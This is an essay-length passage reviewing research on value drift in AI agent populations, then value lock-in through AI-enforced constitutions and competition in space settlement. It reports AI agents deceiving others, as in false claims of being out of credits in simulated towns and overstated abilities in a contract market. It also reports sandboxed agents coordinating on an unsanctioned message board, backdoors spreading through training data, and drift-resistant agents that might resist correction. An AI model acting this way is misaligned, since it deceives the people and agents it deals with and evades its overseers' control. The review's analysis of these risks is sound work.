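Agents can also drift from their goals during a long task. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund, while using news reports and messages to pressure them to cut carbon emissions instead. GPT-4o mini, an older model, drifted from its goal, but the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

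The newer models did worse when they took over GPT-4o mini's work and the record of what it had done. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini that reasoned before acting usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to it. Inheriting a bad record had quite a different effect in a similar test about prioritising hospital patients, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the task. But agents that work in shifts will often inherit one another's records, and a strong model could pick up a weak one's mistakes.

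Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) introduced the hedge fund test in *Technical Report* and tried it on four older models. They scored drift as the drop, under pressure, in the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% scored 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. More emphatic instructions reduced drift in every model. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. All four models drifted somewhat, and they copied patterns from earlier in the record more as it grew longer.

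The models gave up the goal of profit more readily than the goal of protecting the environment, perhaps because training had already given them some concern for it. If so, part of this drift was a return to trained values. Powerful AI systems would presumably also get their values from training, and an experiment that overrides trained values with a paragraph of instructions doesn't test how long they would last. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether agents adopt the values researchers assign them at all.

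### Markets that replace their agents

A group can also change without any of its members changing. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly different system prompts and the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. Every agent began with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, each token an agent wrote cost it one unit. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using an altered copy of the system prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

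At the start, the average agent wrote 309 tokens, so it lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents that wrote less survived longer and passed on their prompts. By the end, the average had fallen to 160 tokens. Accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%, because models do arithmetic badly when they don't write out the steps. In eight of the ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single original agent. The average agent was still losing 60 units a round, so a longer experiment would probably have lowered accuracy further.

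No agent decided to give worse answers. The agents did not know how the market paid them, received no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version that removed two agents at random each round, to check whether rewriting the prompts alone lowered accuracy. Accuracy in that version rose from 38% to 67%, although with only ten runs this could have been chance. In a third version, which fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and charged nothing for tokens, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%.

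Cooperation can rise or fall over generations too. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game in which one agent can give up resources so that another gains more than the first gives up. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers who replaced the rest. Cooperation grew among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those running on GPT-4o and showed no reliable trend among those running on Gemini 1.5.

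Vallinder and Hughes saw this as a simplified picture of how companies release one model after another. But Pilgrim and colleagues observed that Vallinder and Hughes had no version without selection, so the way each model wrote new strategies might explain the trends. Pilgrim and colleagues also described a later experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. These agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Here each agent itself drifted, though the pressure again came from a market.

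### Traits that pass through training data

Companies increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, which gives traits another way to reach the next generation of models. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pass on a preference through data unrelated to that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, followed one such preference through ten generations of models. They trained a small model to favour owls, had it continue 30,000 sequences of numbers and discarded every answer that contained a word. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers and repeated the process with each new model.

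The first model in the chain mentioned owls every time the researchers asked it to choose an animal. The next model mentioned them 55.6% of the time and the tenth generation did so 21.1% of the time, although none of the later models had trained on the word. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the first step, the rate fell by about a tenth of its value with each generation. At that pace, it would be about 7% after twenty generations.

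A model can also carry a trait without showing it. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt used in training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls. But its internal activity still differed from the original model's in the same direction as the owl-loving model's did, and adding that difference to the original model made it start mentioning owls. People who check only a new model's behavior might therefore miss a trait it has inherited.

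The effect may depend on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and Vo and colleagues used that method. They also picked two of their three starting models because these produced plenty of usable number sequences. In the best-known experiments, the preference passes only between models built from the same base. But *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned skills and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off, can also pass in this way.

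Digital minds that copied themselves exactly would avoid this problem, but those that trained successors on their own output might pass on traits that nobody thought to check for.

### Conventions that nobody brought with them

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studied how a group comes to share a rule. In groups of 24 to 200, random pairs of agents each picked a name from a list and earned a reward if they picked the same one. Each agent remembered only its own recent games. The groups still settled on shared names without a leader. They also favoured particular names, even when the agents had shown no preference on their first move.

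Suppose that half of a group of 24 agents says A and the other half says B. When two paired agents give different answers, the one that said A switches 60% of the time and the one that said B switches 40% of the time, independently of each other. Whenever a mismatch changes the balance, B then gains more than twice as often as A. In more than 99.9% of runs, the whole group ends up saying B, which could not be predicted from the agents' first choices alone.

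A determined minority can overturn a convention. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), large enough groups of agents that refused to change their choice switched whole populations of up to 10,000 from one colour name to another. Beliefs may be harder to shift. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that dislodging an established belief was harder than preventing its spread. If norms among powerful AIs worked like this, people who influenced them early would have an advantage over later reformers. In the same experiments, giving an agent a simple prior belief could make it accept almost anything from others or nothing at all, which suggests that designers would have some control.

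Choosing a name is not a moral matter, and a shared habit isn't necessarily a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a norm also involves expectations about what others do and approve of, which researchers cannot infer from behaviour alone. This is a particular problem when agents run on the same model, since the shared model may be the only reason they act alike.

Agents sometimes coordinate even when their operators mean to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

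### Fifteen days in five simulated towns

In longer experiments, all three changes can happen at once. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI put ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The agents had the same jobs and laws against theft, violence and arson. They could vote to change the laws, and they died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. In four of the towns, all the agents ran on one model, which was different for each town. The fifth town mixed the four models.

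| Town | Survivors | Crimes | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | none | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | rose throughout | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | none; all dead within four days | rose fast until the collapse | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | none | few | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | rose fast, then levelled off | 15 |

The number of laws that agents in a town wrote was a poor guide to their honesty. Agents in the Claude town wrote the most laws and committed no crimes, but they also had the most cases of proven deception. In 18 cases, an agent claimed to be out of credits and said it would shut down unless others sent some, though it still had credits left.

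Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6% of their actions in a town of only Grok agents, but in only 0.4% in a mixed town. Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town and committed them in 0.04% of their actions in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues concluded that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. The evidence for Claude is weak because it rests on three crimes in 8,168 actions. The change for Grok was larger, but the all-Grok town lasted only four days, so the two Grok rates come from very different lengths of time and conditions.

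Crime levelled off in the mixed town, possibly because the agents had learned restraint, but possibly because seven of the ten had died and fewer criminals were left. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes, while the third committed three, so neither the model nor the town fully explains how an agent behaved. Akkil and colleagues published figures from one run of each town, but they found that repeated runs went much the same way overall.

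### Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum only for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Its agents debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion based on crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. Many people took this as a sign that machines were developing their own culture.

Much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came from people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) used the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous agents from those prompted by people. The software behind most accounts wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, but a person can prompt one at any time. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to seem autonomous, and 54.8% posted so irregularly that a person was probably involved. The rest were unclear. None of the six episodes that went viral began with a clearly autonomous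 agent. Four accounts wrote about a third of all comments. A security lapse also revealed that roughly 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have.

Irregular posting times may indicate that a human is controlling an agent, but a technical fault could also cause them. A 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook provided a check, because people had to log their agents back in afterwards. Nearly 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown were irregular posters. Regular posters weren't fully independent either, since people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, according to *When Agents Talk* (2026).

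Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, analysed 100 days of posts by about 179,000 agents on the site. Posts within many specialised communities grew more alike, while the vocabularies of different communities moved apart. Agents that stayed for a long time hardly changed, which suggests that they were not learning to write like their neighbours. Newcomers already wrote in a similar way to the community they joined, and agents that fitted in stayed active for longer. Posts close to a community's usual style also tended to receive more votes.

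The communities therefore changed mainly because of which agents joined and stayed. The agents seem to have had no long-term memory, so they had little chance to learn, and their owners' instructions probably helped determine which communities they joined or left.

### What this suggests about a post-transition world

Like the models in the wargames, these agents are far weaker than post-transition systems would be, and most ran for at most a few dozen rounds or a few weeks. An AI that planned for centuries would have a strong reason to protect its goals, because it would stop pursuing them if they changed. It might regularly compare itself with a stored copy to check for changes. Newer models already resist pressure that swayed older ones, although so far only in short tests.

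Menon and colleagues pointed out, however, that an agent that resists drift may also resist correction. If its developers had given it the wrong goals, that resistance would make the mistake harder to fix.

Goals could drift in a large population of AIs even if each one is reliable. Suppose an AI has a one-in-a-million chance each day of a lasting change in its goals. It would have a 96% chance of staying unchanged for a century. But among a million such AIs, about one would change every day, and if AIs can copy themselves freely, one changed AI can be enough to start selection. Error-checking could make such changes much rarer, but it would have to cover every copy.

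In the arithmetic market, accuracy collapsed although no agent's instructions changed, so protecting the agents' goals from change would not have helped. Fining wrong answers did help, but Pilgrim and colleagues could impose the fine because they controlled the whole market. In a multipolar world, nobody could set the rules for every market.

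## How a constitution enforced by AI could stop value drift

Even if nobody can set the rules for every market, a society could protect its own values if its rules never changed and their enforcer never died, defected or lost interest. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that faithfully pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper argues that such institutions are feasible, not that they are likely or desirable.

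The idea needed a fuller defence. A year earlier, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky had listed lock-in among the weakest points of his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill (2025) used the proposal in *Persistent Path-Dependence* to answer people who think that the effects of anything we do, except preventing extinction, will eventually disappear.

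### What lock-in means

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty beforehand about how it will turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. Human extinction is one example of lock-in. Global value lock-in happens when many different values might have ended up guiding powerful actors, but from then on all such actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt others. It need not last for ever, but it must last millions of years and substantially affect how good the future is.

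Ord defined lock-in as the point at which key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. That excludes the case of an immortal dictator who could change society at any time but never will. The newer definition covers this case, but it does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of people who have thought for centuries and would still listen to a good argument.

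A locked-in society can also keep changing. It might go through endless booms and busts, or its government might be transformed many times after one country's victory has settled what kind of future is likely.

### Building the enforcer

MacAskill starts with a single dominant power that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. This power trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it. The AGI can preserve much more of the founders' intentions than a written text can. We cannot ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology, but an AGI that had spent years discussing hard cases with a constitution's founders could say what they would probably have wanted. The founders might also store emulations of their own brains.

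The power then gives the AGI the means to enforce the constitution. The AGI could run the country itself, or every military and police robot could obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AGI, and stop anyone from building armed machines with other loyalties.

Next, the power stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all. Small errors are easy to fix by comparing copies. Suppose each stored bit has a one in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. A file of a million gigabytes would then pick up about 80,000 errors a day. If the power keeps five copies and resets every bit daily to the majority value, the chance of losing even one bit in a billion years is about 0.003%, provided the errors are independent and someone keeps replacing the hardware.

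An AI can change as it learns even if its original version is stored perfectly, so the last step is to reload the original whenever there is doubt about later versions. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court to interpret the American constitution.

All of this requires people to know how to give an AI the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues thought people would need to solve only a fairly easy version of that problem. Human-level AI would be enough, and its goals could differ slightly from its makers', since human generations also pass on their values imperfectly. The AI could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant power could ban better ones. But if there were several powers, each would need an enforcer that could keep up with its rivals' AI.

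### What made past regimes change

| Cause of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | After the pharaoh Akhenaten died, Egypt gradually returned to the gods he had suppressed | Rulers or AIs that do not age |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Armed forces made up of loyal AIs |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism spread | Having little left to invent |
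| Outside powers | Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war and fell after 12 years | A world government, or territory that is very hard to conquer |

It is unclear how much ideological change comes from rulers dying. Caplan thought that succession was by far the biggest source of such change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Immortality would therefore do little to keep a ruler in power if their generals could still rebel.

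Loyal AI forces would make a bigger difference, and they could also watch everyone else. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so an AI guard for one person would have cost about $88,000 a year. If the price fell a hundredfold, the guard would cost less than $900 a year. Finnveden and colleagues doubted such extreme surveillance would be necessary, since a dominant power might only have to prevent people from building weapons of mass destruction or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

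MacAskill adds three technologies that would give people alive during the transition more control over later values. The first is immortality. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the army and the police with himself. The second is the ability to design successors. Most new minds will probably be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, so a dictatorship could create only citizens who approved of it and might not need to spy on them. The third is self-modification. A zealot could choose to be permanently certain of a religion, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to make their own moral views unshakeable.

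### From ten years to ten million

Leaders could achieve permanent control in stages. MacAskill describes leaders who can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine added more than a year to life expectancy every year.

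Making each period twice as long as the last is not quite enough for the leaders to last for ever. If they had a 90% chance of surviving each period, they would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of surviving twenty, or about ten million years. Eventually they would almost certainly fall. MacAskill notes that lasting for ever requires the yearly risk to fall faster than in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time that has passed, and doubling the periods at a constant risk per period only matches that rate. But even a 12% chance of lasting ten million years would make the first few decades extraordinarily important.

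The decisive moment could also come before anyone has the technology for permanent control. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have shaped the far future, if their country wins the race to superintelligence and builds its institutions on their liberal ideas. Some of the influence we attribute to the AI transition would then come from the country's founding in the 1780s.

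Rulers have plenty of reasons to try to stop value drift. They have often killed to preserve an ideology. Pope Innocent III, for example, launched a crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a dissenting Christian sect in southern France. Finnveden and colleagues add that if AI greatly speeds up wars and revolutions, leaders may need a much more stable society just for their rule to last their own lifetimes. Making that stability last longer might then take little extra effort.

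### Why this answers the objection from drift

The objection assumes that values will keep changing. In the earlier example, a society had a 10% chance each century of switching between a better and a worse state, and a choice made today kept only 11% of its effect after ten centuries. If an enforcer cut that chance to 0.01%, the choice would keep 82% of its effect after 1,000 centuries, and people who lived later would have much less to decide.

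Stopping value drift this way does not require a singleton. Suppose four powers control 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all resources, and each fixes its own constitution during the transition. If none can take resources from the others, the transition has settled which values survive and what share of resources serves each. Treaties enforced by AI systems or a lasting defensive advantage could protect these shares. MacAskill points out that a defensive advantage does not fix values by itself, since ideas can still cross borders. And a constitution without secure borders lasts only until someone conquers the country. Several powers would therefore need both fixed constitutions and secure borders, and even then the proposal would address only drift, not war.

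MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. On this estimate, knowing everything that will happen this century would remove about a third of our uncertainty, measured this way, about how good the future will be. He attributes most of the fall to events other than extinction or AI takeover.

He gives two arguments against treating extinction as a special case. First, if humans died out, he thinks another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation on Earth eventually, and he puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe at about 50%. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here rather than whether anyone does. Second, an AI takeover would probably still leave a growing civilisation of AIs, so anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run is already judging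 one civilisation worse than another. If we can make that judgement, we can also compare futures under different human powers.

However, the estimate only partly supports the hinge claim, because it leaves two-thirds of the uncertainty to be settled later. If the next century also settled a third of what remained, it would settle 22% of the original total, not far below this century's 33%. For the transition to be unique, later centuries would have to settle much less. That is plausible if AI removes the causes of change, but lock-in may take longer. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if there is a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, society will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 10% in the first century and 63% within a thousand years. The hinge could then be a century long after the AI transition.

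### Applying old rules to a new world

Suppose a constitution gives every adult one vote, but was written by people who never imagined a mind that could make a thousand copies of itself the day before an election. The AI enforcing the constitution has to learn about copying before it can decide who votes, and what it learns might change its values. Someone then has to judge whether the change is drift or a sensible response to new facts.

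Finnveden and colleagues suggest several signs of drift. A later version might plainly contradict what the founders said. The original might be sure, after hearing a fair summary of a later version's plans, that they break a rule it never wanted broken. Or copies of the original might reach different verdicts after hearing the same arguments in a different order. The society could therefore wake many copies of the original for each important decision, brief them differently and let them argue. For routine work, it could frequently reset its AIs to a tested version, which would also stop them from inheriting bad records. Some present-day agents have inherited such records in experiments.

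Voting among copies works well against random errors. If each of 11 copies independently had a 1% chance of judging wrongly, a majority would be wrong about once in two billion decisions. But voting doesn't help when all the copies make the same mistake. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that some clever but false argument would mislead every copy, that would be about two million times more likely than a majority going wrong through random errors.

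Tests have a similar weakness. An AI with bad intentions could behave well until it saw something that no tester could produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues proposed supervising an AI closely whenever something unprecedented happens and inspecting its internal workings for hidden plans. They were less certain that an AI's goals would stay stable than they were of their claims about storing information and defeating rebels. Even so, they thought it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years if no aliens interfered.

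As a last resort, a society could avoid whatever confused its enforcers by banning certain arguments, stopping all progress in philosophy, or stopping technological progress as well. This might keep its values stable for millions of years, but a society that stopped technological progress too early could never leave Earth, and would die when the ageing Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

### Rivals that keep changing

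A society that stops developing is safe only if everyone else stops too. If its economy stood still while a rival's grew 2% a year, the rival's would be about a thousand times larger after 350 years. Readers of MacAskill's short version of the argument on LessWrong, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, raised this objection, and one wrote that those who lock themselves in will lose to those who can still change.

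The best reply is that an AI with fixed goals can still change its methods. People often have to adopt new beliefs before they will act differently. For instance, a monarchy may last longer if its subjects believe that God chose the king, but an AI could support the king without that belief. Finnveden and colleagues therefore expect values to restrict AIs' behavior much less than people's. An AI that wanted to preserve a religion could build the same factories and weapons as one that wanted to abolish it.

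An AI-enforced constitution doesn't stop value drift in the world as a whole if the values it protects put a country at a disadvantage. A constitution that required human approval for every important decision would slow its country down, and an ordinary country would probably drop the rule. An AI enforcer would keep the rule in place, so the country would keep its values but lose influence. Even if every power's values stayed fixed, the world's values would still drift as influence shifted between powers.

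Hanson doubts that immortal AIs would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he pointed out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal yet change their values greatly, and that software decays even though it does not age. He concluded that only a single power that took over the whole world could impose its values on everyone. The only route to such a takeover that seemed adequate to him was an AI improving itself so fast that it left everyone else behind, which he considers unlikely.

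Finnveden and colleagues would partly agree with Hanson, since their argument is strongest for an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. But Hanson's comparison with firms and nations leaves out what is new in the proposal, since no firm can bring back its founder, exactly as he was on the first day, to judge its latest strategy. A group of powers that could all do this might keep their values fixed, but how long they did so would depend on whether they could defend what they had.

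Hanson bases his fear that a world government would decay partly on the examples in *Will World Government Rot?*. Each change to a large program tends to make its parts depend on one another in new ways, until further changes become so difficult that engineers start over. Laws also grow more tangled, though rulers sometimes simplify them, as the Roman emperor Justinian did. The stored original would not decay like this, but the laws, machines and institutions around it might. After a million years, the original might need a very long briefing to understand what it was judging, and the AIs briefing it would have a great deal of influence.

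He also argued that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that aliens could end a lock-in, since they might be at least as strong as us when we meet them. Lock-in therefore can't be guaranteed to last for ever, but a billion years is ten million centuries. If people during the AI transition determined the values of all those centuries, the transition would be a hinge by any reasonable definition.

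### Whose standard makes drift bad

Stopping value drift also stops moral improvement. If an educated European in 1600 had been able to build an enforcer, we might still be living under moral beliefs that we find appalling. MacAskill suggests that moral progress, like scientific progress, may depend partly on new generations who don't share their elders' views. If so, people who design their successors could end moral progress without meaning to. He also thinks that dictators are more likely than most people to be sadists or psychopaths. If one of them fixed the world's values, the transition would be both a hinge of history and an existential catastrophe.

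Under this objection, a change of values counts as drift if earlier actors would not endorse it. In the earlier calculation, stopping drift tripled the value of the future, but only by the values of the people whose values survived. People who came to hold the new values might see no loss from drift.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* distinguishes between two kinds of people. One wants to help the poor and believes that this is best, but would still want it after learning that something else was better. The other wants to do whatever is best and would change course on learning what that is. The first would see any move away from present values as a loss. The second would object only to changes that come from force, manipulation or competition, and would welcome those that come from better arguments. The second person would therefore not want a constitution that banned philosophy,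 however well it prevented drift.

Hanson instead judges a culture by whether it can adapt. In The Trajectory's interview *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, he warned that humanity is losing the adaptability that once made civilisations robust. By this standard, a culture can drift into danger even if everyone in it approves of every step, and locking in its values would only make the danger permanent. He also suspects that many people want a central authority to restrain competition because they are sure today's values are best and fear those values would lose.

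Finnveden and colleagues see a case for institutions that resist all change except through a few processes that people endorse in advance, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. A constitution of this kind would need an enforcer as strong as a dictator's constitution would need. It would also need rules about creating new voters, such as the limits on copying that Shulman and Bostrom proposed.

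## The race to settle space

Settlers around other stars would live beyond the reach of any government on Earth. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and tens of thousands of years to cross the Milky Way. War and value drift could therefore continue among distant settlements long after rivals on Earth had made peace. But these distances might also make settlements so hard to attack that war between them would not be worthwhile, and whoever arrived first would then keep what they had taken.

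### Settlers who burn everything for speed

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) asked what kind of settlers would end up at the front of an expanding civilisation. In his model, small craft called seeds land at stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over empty stars, so each star goes to whoever reaches it first. The settlers have varied values, and each colony makes its own decisions.

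Suppose that two groups race to settle the same stars, and each hop covers 1,000 light years at 90% of the speed of light. One group spends 1,000 years building a civilisation at each star before it launches its seeds, and the other spends only 100. After ten hops, the faster group is about 9,000 years ahead and has taken every star on the way. A colony can't launch at once, because it needs time to build enough seeds for at least one to survive the journey. Hanson found that colonies at the very front do little more than this, so on average only one of the seeds each colony launches founds another colony. They also devote many resources to making seeds tough, since doubling a seed's toughness could raise its chance of surviving the trip from one in a trillion to one in a million.

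Settlers who want anything besides speed fall behind, so the frontier fills with the descendants of those who want only speed. Colonies left behind by the wave of settlement keep their ancestors' preferences, so even they hurry after it instead of building anything that lasts. Hanson compared this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. He partly wanted to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, since such a wave could have passed long ago and missed our Sun.

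This selection takes many generations. If one type of settler founds 10% more colonies per generation than another, it needs about 96 generations to grow from 1% of all colonies to 99%. *Space races*, a paper on how to settle the universe quickly, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops, whereas seeds could also fly directly to very distant targets. Crossing the Milky Way in hops of 10 light years would take 10,000 generations, which is more than enough for this selection, but crossing it in hops of 10,000 light years would take only ten, which is too few.

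The outcome also depends on what people agree to before anyone leaves. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of settlers' personalities will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during "a crucial era". If that era comes soon after the AI transition, Hanson's model supports the idea that this period will have an unusually large influence on the long-term future.

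### Races that agreements could stop

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the same problem in *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk in San Francisco. He assumed that AI will eventually do almost every job better than people can, and that developers will have learned to give AI the goals they intend. He asked whether good values could still lose.

People could become useless as workers without their values losing influence. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents decide what the work is for. AI systems could similarly trade, build and fight on behalf of people, who would decide what to do with the proceeds.

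Some races waste resources that every competitor would rather keep. Suppose that two powers could each settle 50 galaxies, but each burns 40% of its share trying to stay ahead of the other. Each ends up with the equivalent of 30 galaxies, and would have had more if both had gone slowly. Arms races have the same structure. Carlsmith was fairly optimistic about these cases because nobody wants the waste and better technology should make agreements easier to enforce. The powers would still face a commitment problem, which an AI-enforced treaty might solve if they signed it before their ships were too far apart to police.

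### When good values are a handicap

Carlsmith was more worried about competitors who gain an advantage from the content of their values. The usual reason not to worry about this is the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he took from Paul Christiano. For example, a utilitarian competing with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips can gather resources the same way the AI does, then use them to make happy people instead of paperclips. If this always worked, a group with good values that began with 30% of the world's resources would keep roughly that share.

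A treaty to limit the race might not work against AIs with what Carlsmith called "locust-like" value systems, which want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. Such an AI might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, and a treaty could not prevent this because the burning is part of what it wants. A paperclip maximiser would not burn the galaxy, since it wants it for paperclips, and neither would a utilitarian. An arms race with locust-like AIs would be just as hard to stop, since they enjoy building weapons.

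The speed of light limits how much the locusts would gain from the burning. Getting closer to that limit takes more and more energy, and going from 99% of the speed of light to 99.9% takes about 3.5 times as much. A rival can be only about 0.1% faster than settlers who already fly at 99.9%, so settlers with a 1,000-year head start would stay ahead for about a million light years if neither side stopped for long. Locusts that set out 1,000 years late would overtake nobody inside the Milky Way, but they could still win most of the distant galaxies. Everyone else would lose more by starting later, perhaps to think about ethics first, than by flying slower ships.

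Carlsmith listed other possible handicaps. Good agents may refuse to lie, steal, or use strategies that cause suffering. They may have to protect frail human bodies, spend resources on keeping their own values from drifting, or pause to reflect while others act. An audience member pointed out that bad agents could have some of these handicaps too. Carlsmith agreed that he had made his argument easier by choosing whichever rival would do best, and that competition might never produce that rival. But he also thought there was steady pressure toward locusts. An agent that starts to value power for its own sake may gain a small advantage over one that values it only as a means, so selection could produce something like locusts even if nobody tried to build them.

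He was unsure how bad a locust world would be. Locusts would have to be intelligent to build spaceships and win wars, and consciousness might come with that kind of intelligence. Their world might also stay varied, like an ecosystem. But he doubted that love, beauty or kindness to the weak would survive. He found it plausible that unrestrained competition would be really bad, and thought this was reason enough not to simply let it happen.

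### The cost of stopping them

The obvious remedy is to stop anyone from creating locusts, or to stop locusts from growing powerful. Carlsmith's examples of the rules this would require include limits on settling space, reproduction, new technology and weapons. He found these rules frightening and compared them to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

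To control competition, somebody would have to foresee which values were dangerous and keep watching for them inside every company, army and colony, without freezing all change. People who favour such control usually imagine a wise version of it, but they might get a totalitarian one, or one that, like a medieval guild, keeps out anybody better. Carlsmith still concluded that the best futures probably need a good deal of control over competition, at least where locusts are concerned.

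A civilisation that restrained its own competitors could still lose to alien locusts, a danger Hanson raised about any world government. Carlsmith guessed that no aliens are within reach, because life may be extremely rare.

### Whether anyone could conquer a distant settlement

The controls would matter less if locusts could not take what others had already settled. In an article for Nautilus, the philosopher Émile Torres argued that settling space could make human extinction more likely, drawing on evolutionary biology, international relations theory and the work of the political scientist Daniel Deudney, author of *Dark Skies*. Torres argued that settlers on different worlds would grow apart in body and culture, and that each would have reason to fear the others because no government could keep the peace between them. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*,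 a reply to Torres, calls this "Hobbesian picture" largely flawed and warns that taking such fears too seriously could lead people to delay or abandon settlement.

Recent calculations make the disagreement more precise. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin explained an analysis by Beren Millidge, who considers a war between two civilisations that each control a galaxy and have nothing left to invent. The galaxies are 2.5 million light years apart, about as far as Andromeda is from us. The attacker can use lasers, missiles or an invasion fleet.

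An attacker that combined the light of many stars into a beam of 10<sup>35</sup> watts and focused it on Earth could deliver enough energy to blow the planet apart in about a thousandth of a second, with no warning. An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, argues that focusing the beam would be harder than Millidge assumed. Light spreads as it travels, and a wider mirror reduces the spread. With infrared light and mirrors 1,000 kilometres wide, the beam would be nearly 60 million kilometres across when it arrived. Hitting a spot 600 kilometres across would take a mirror almost 100 million kilometres wide. (The critique gives a figure at least a thousand times larger, but that doesn't follow from its own formula for infrared light.) But even the badly focused beam would deliver enough energy to boil away Earth's oceans in about a second.

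A moving target would be much safer. The attacker sees where things were 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. A space habitat that changed its speed by 1 kilometre a second over those 5 million years could be anywhere within about 17 light years of where the attacker expected it. Covering every possible position would spread the energy too thinly. The full beam would need about seven billion years to burn through one metre of rock across the whole face of a galaxy as wide as the Milky Way.

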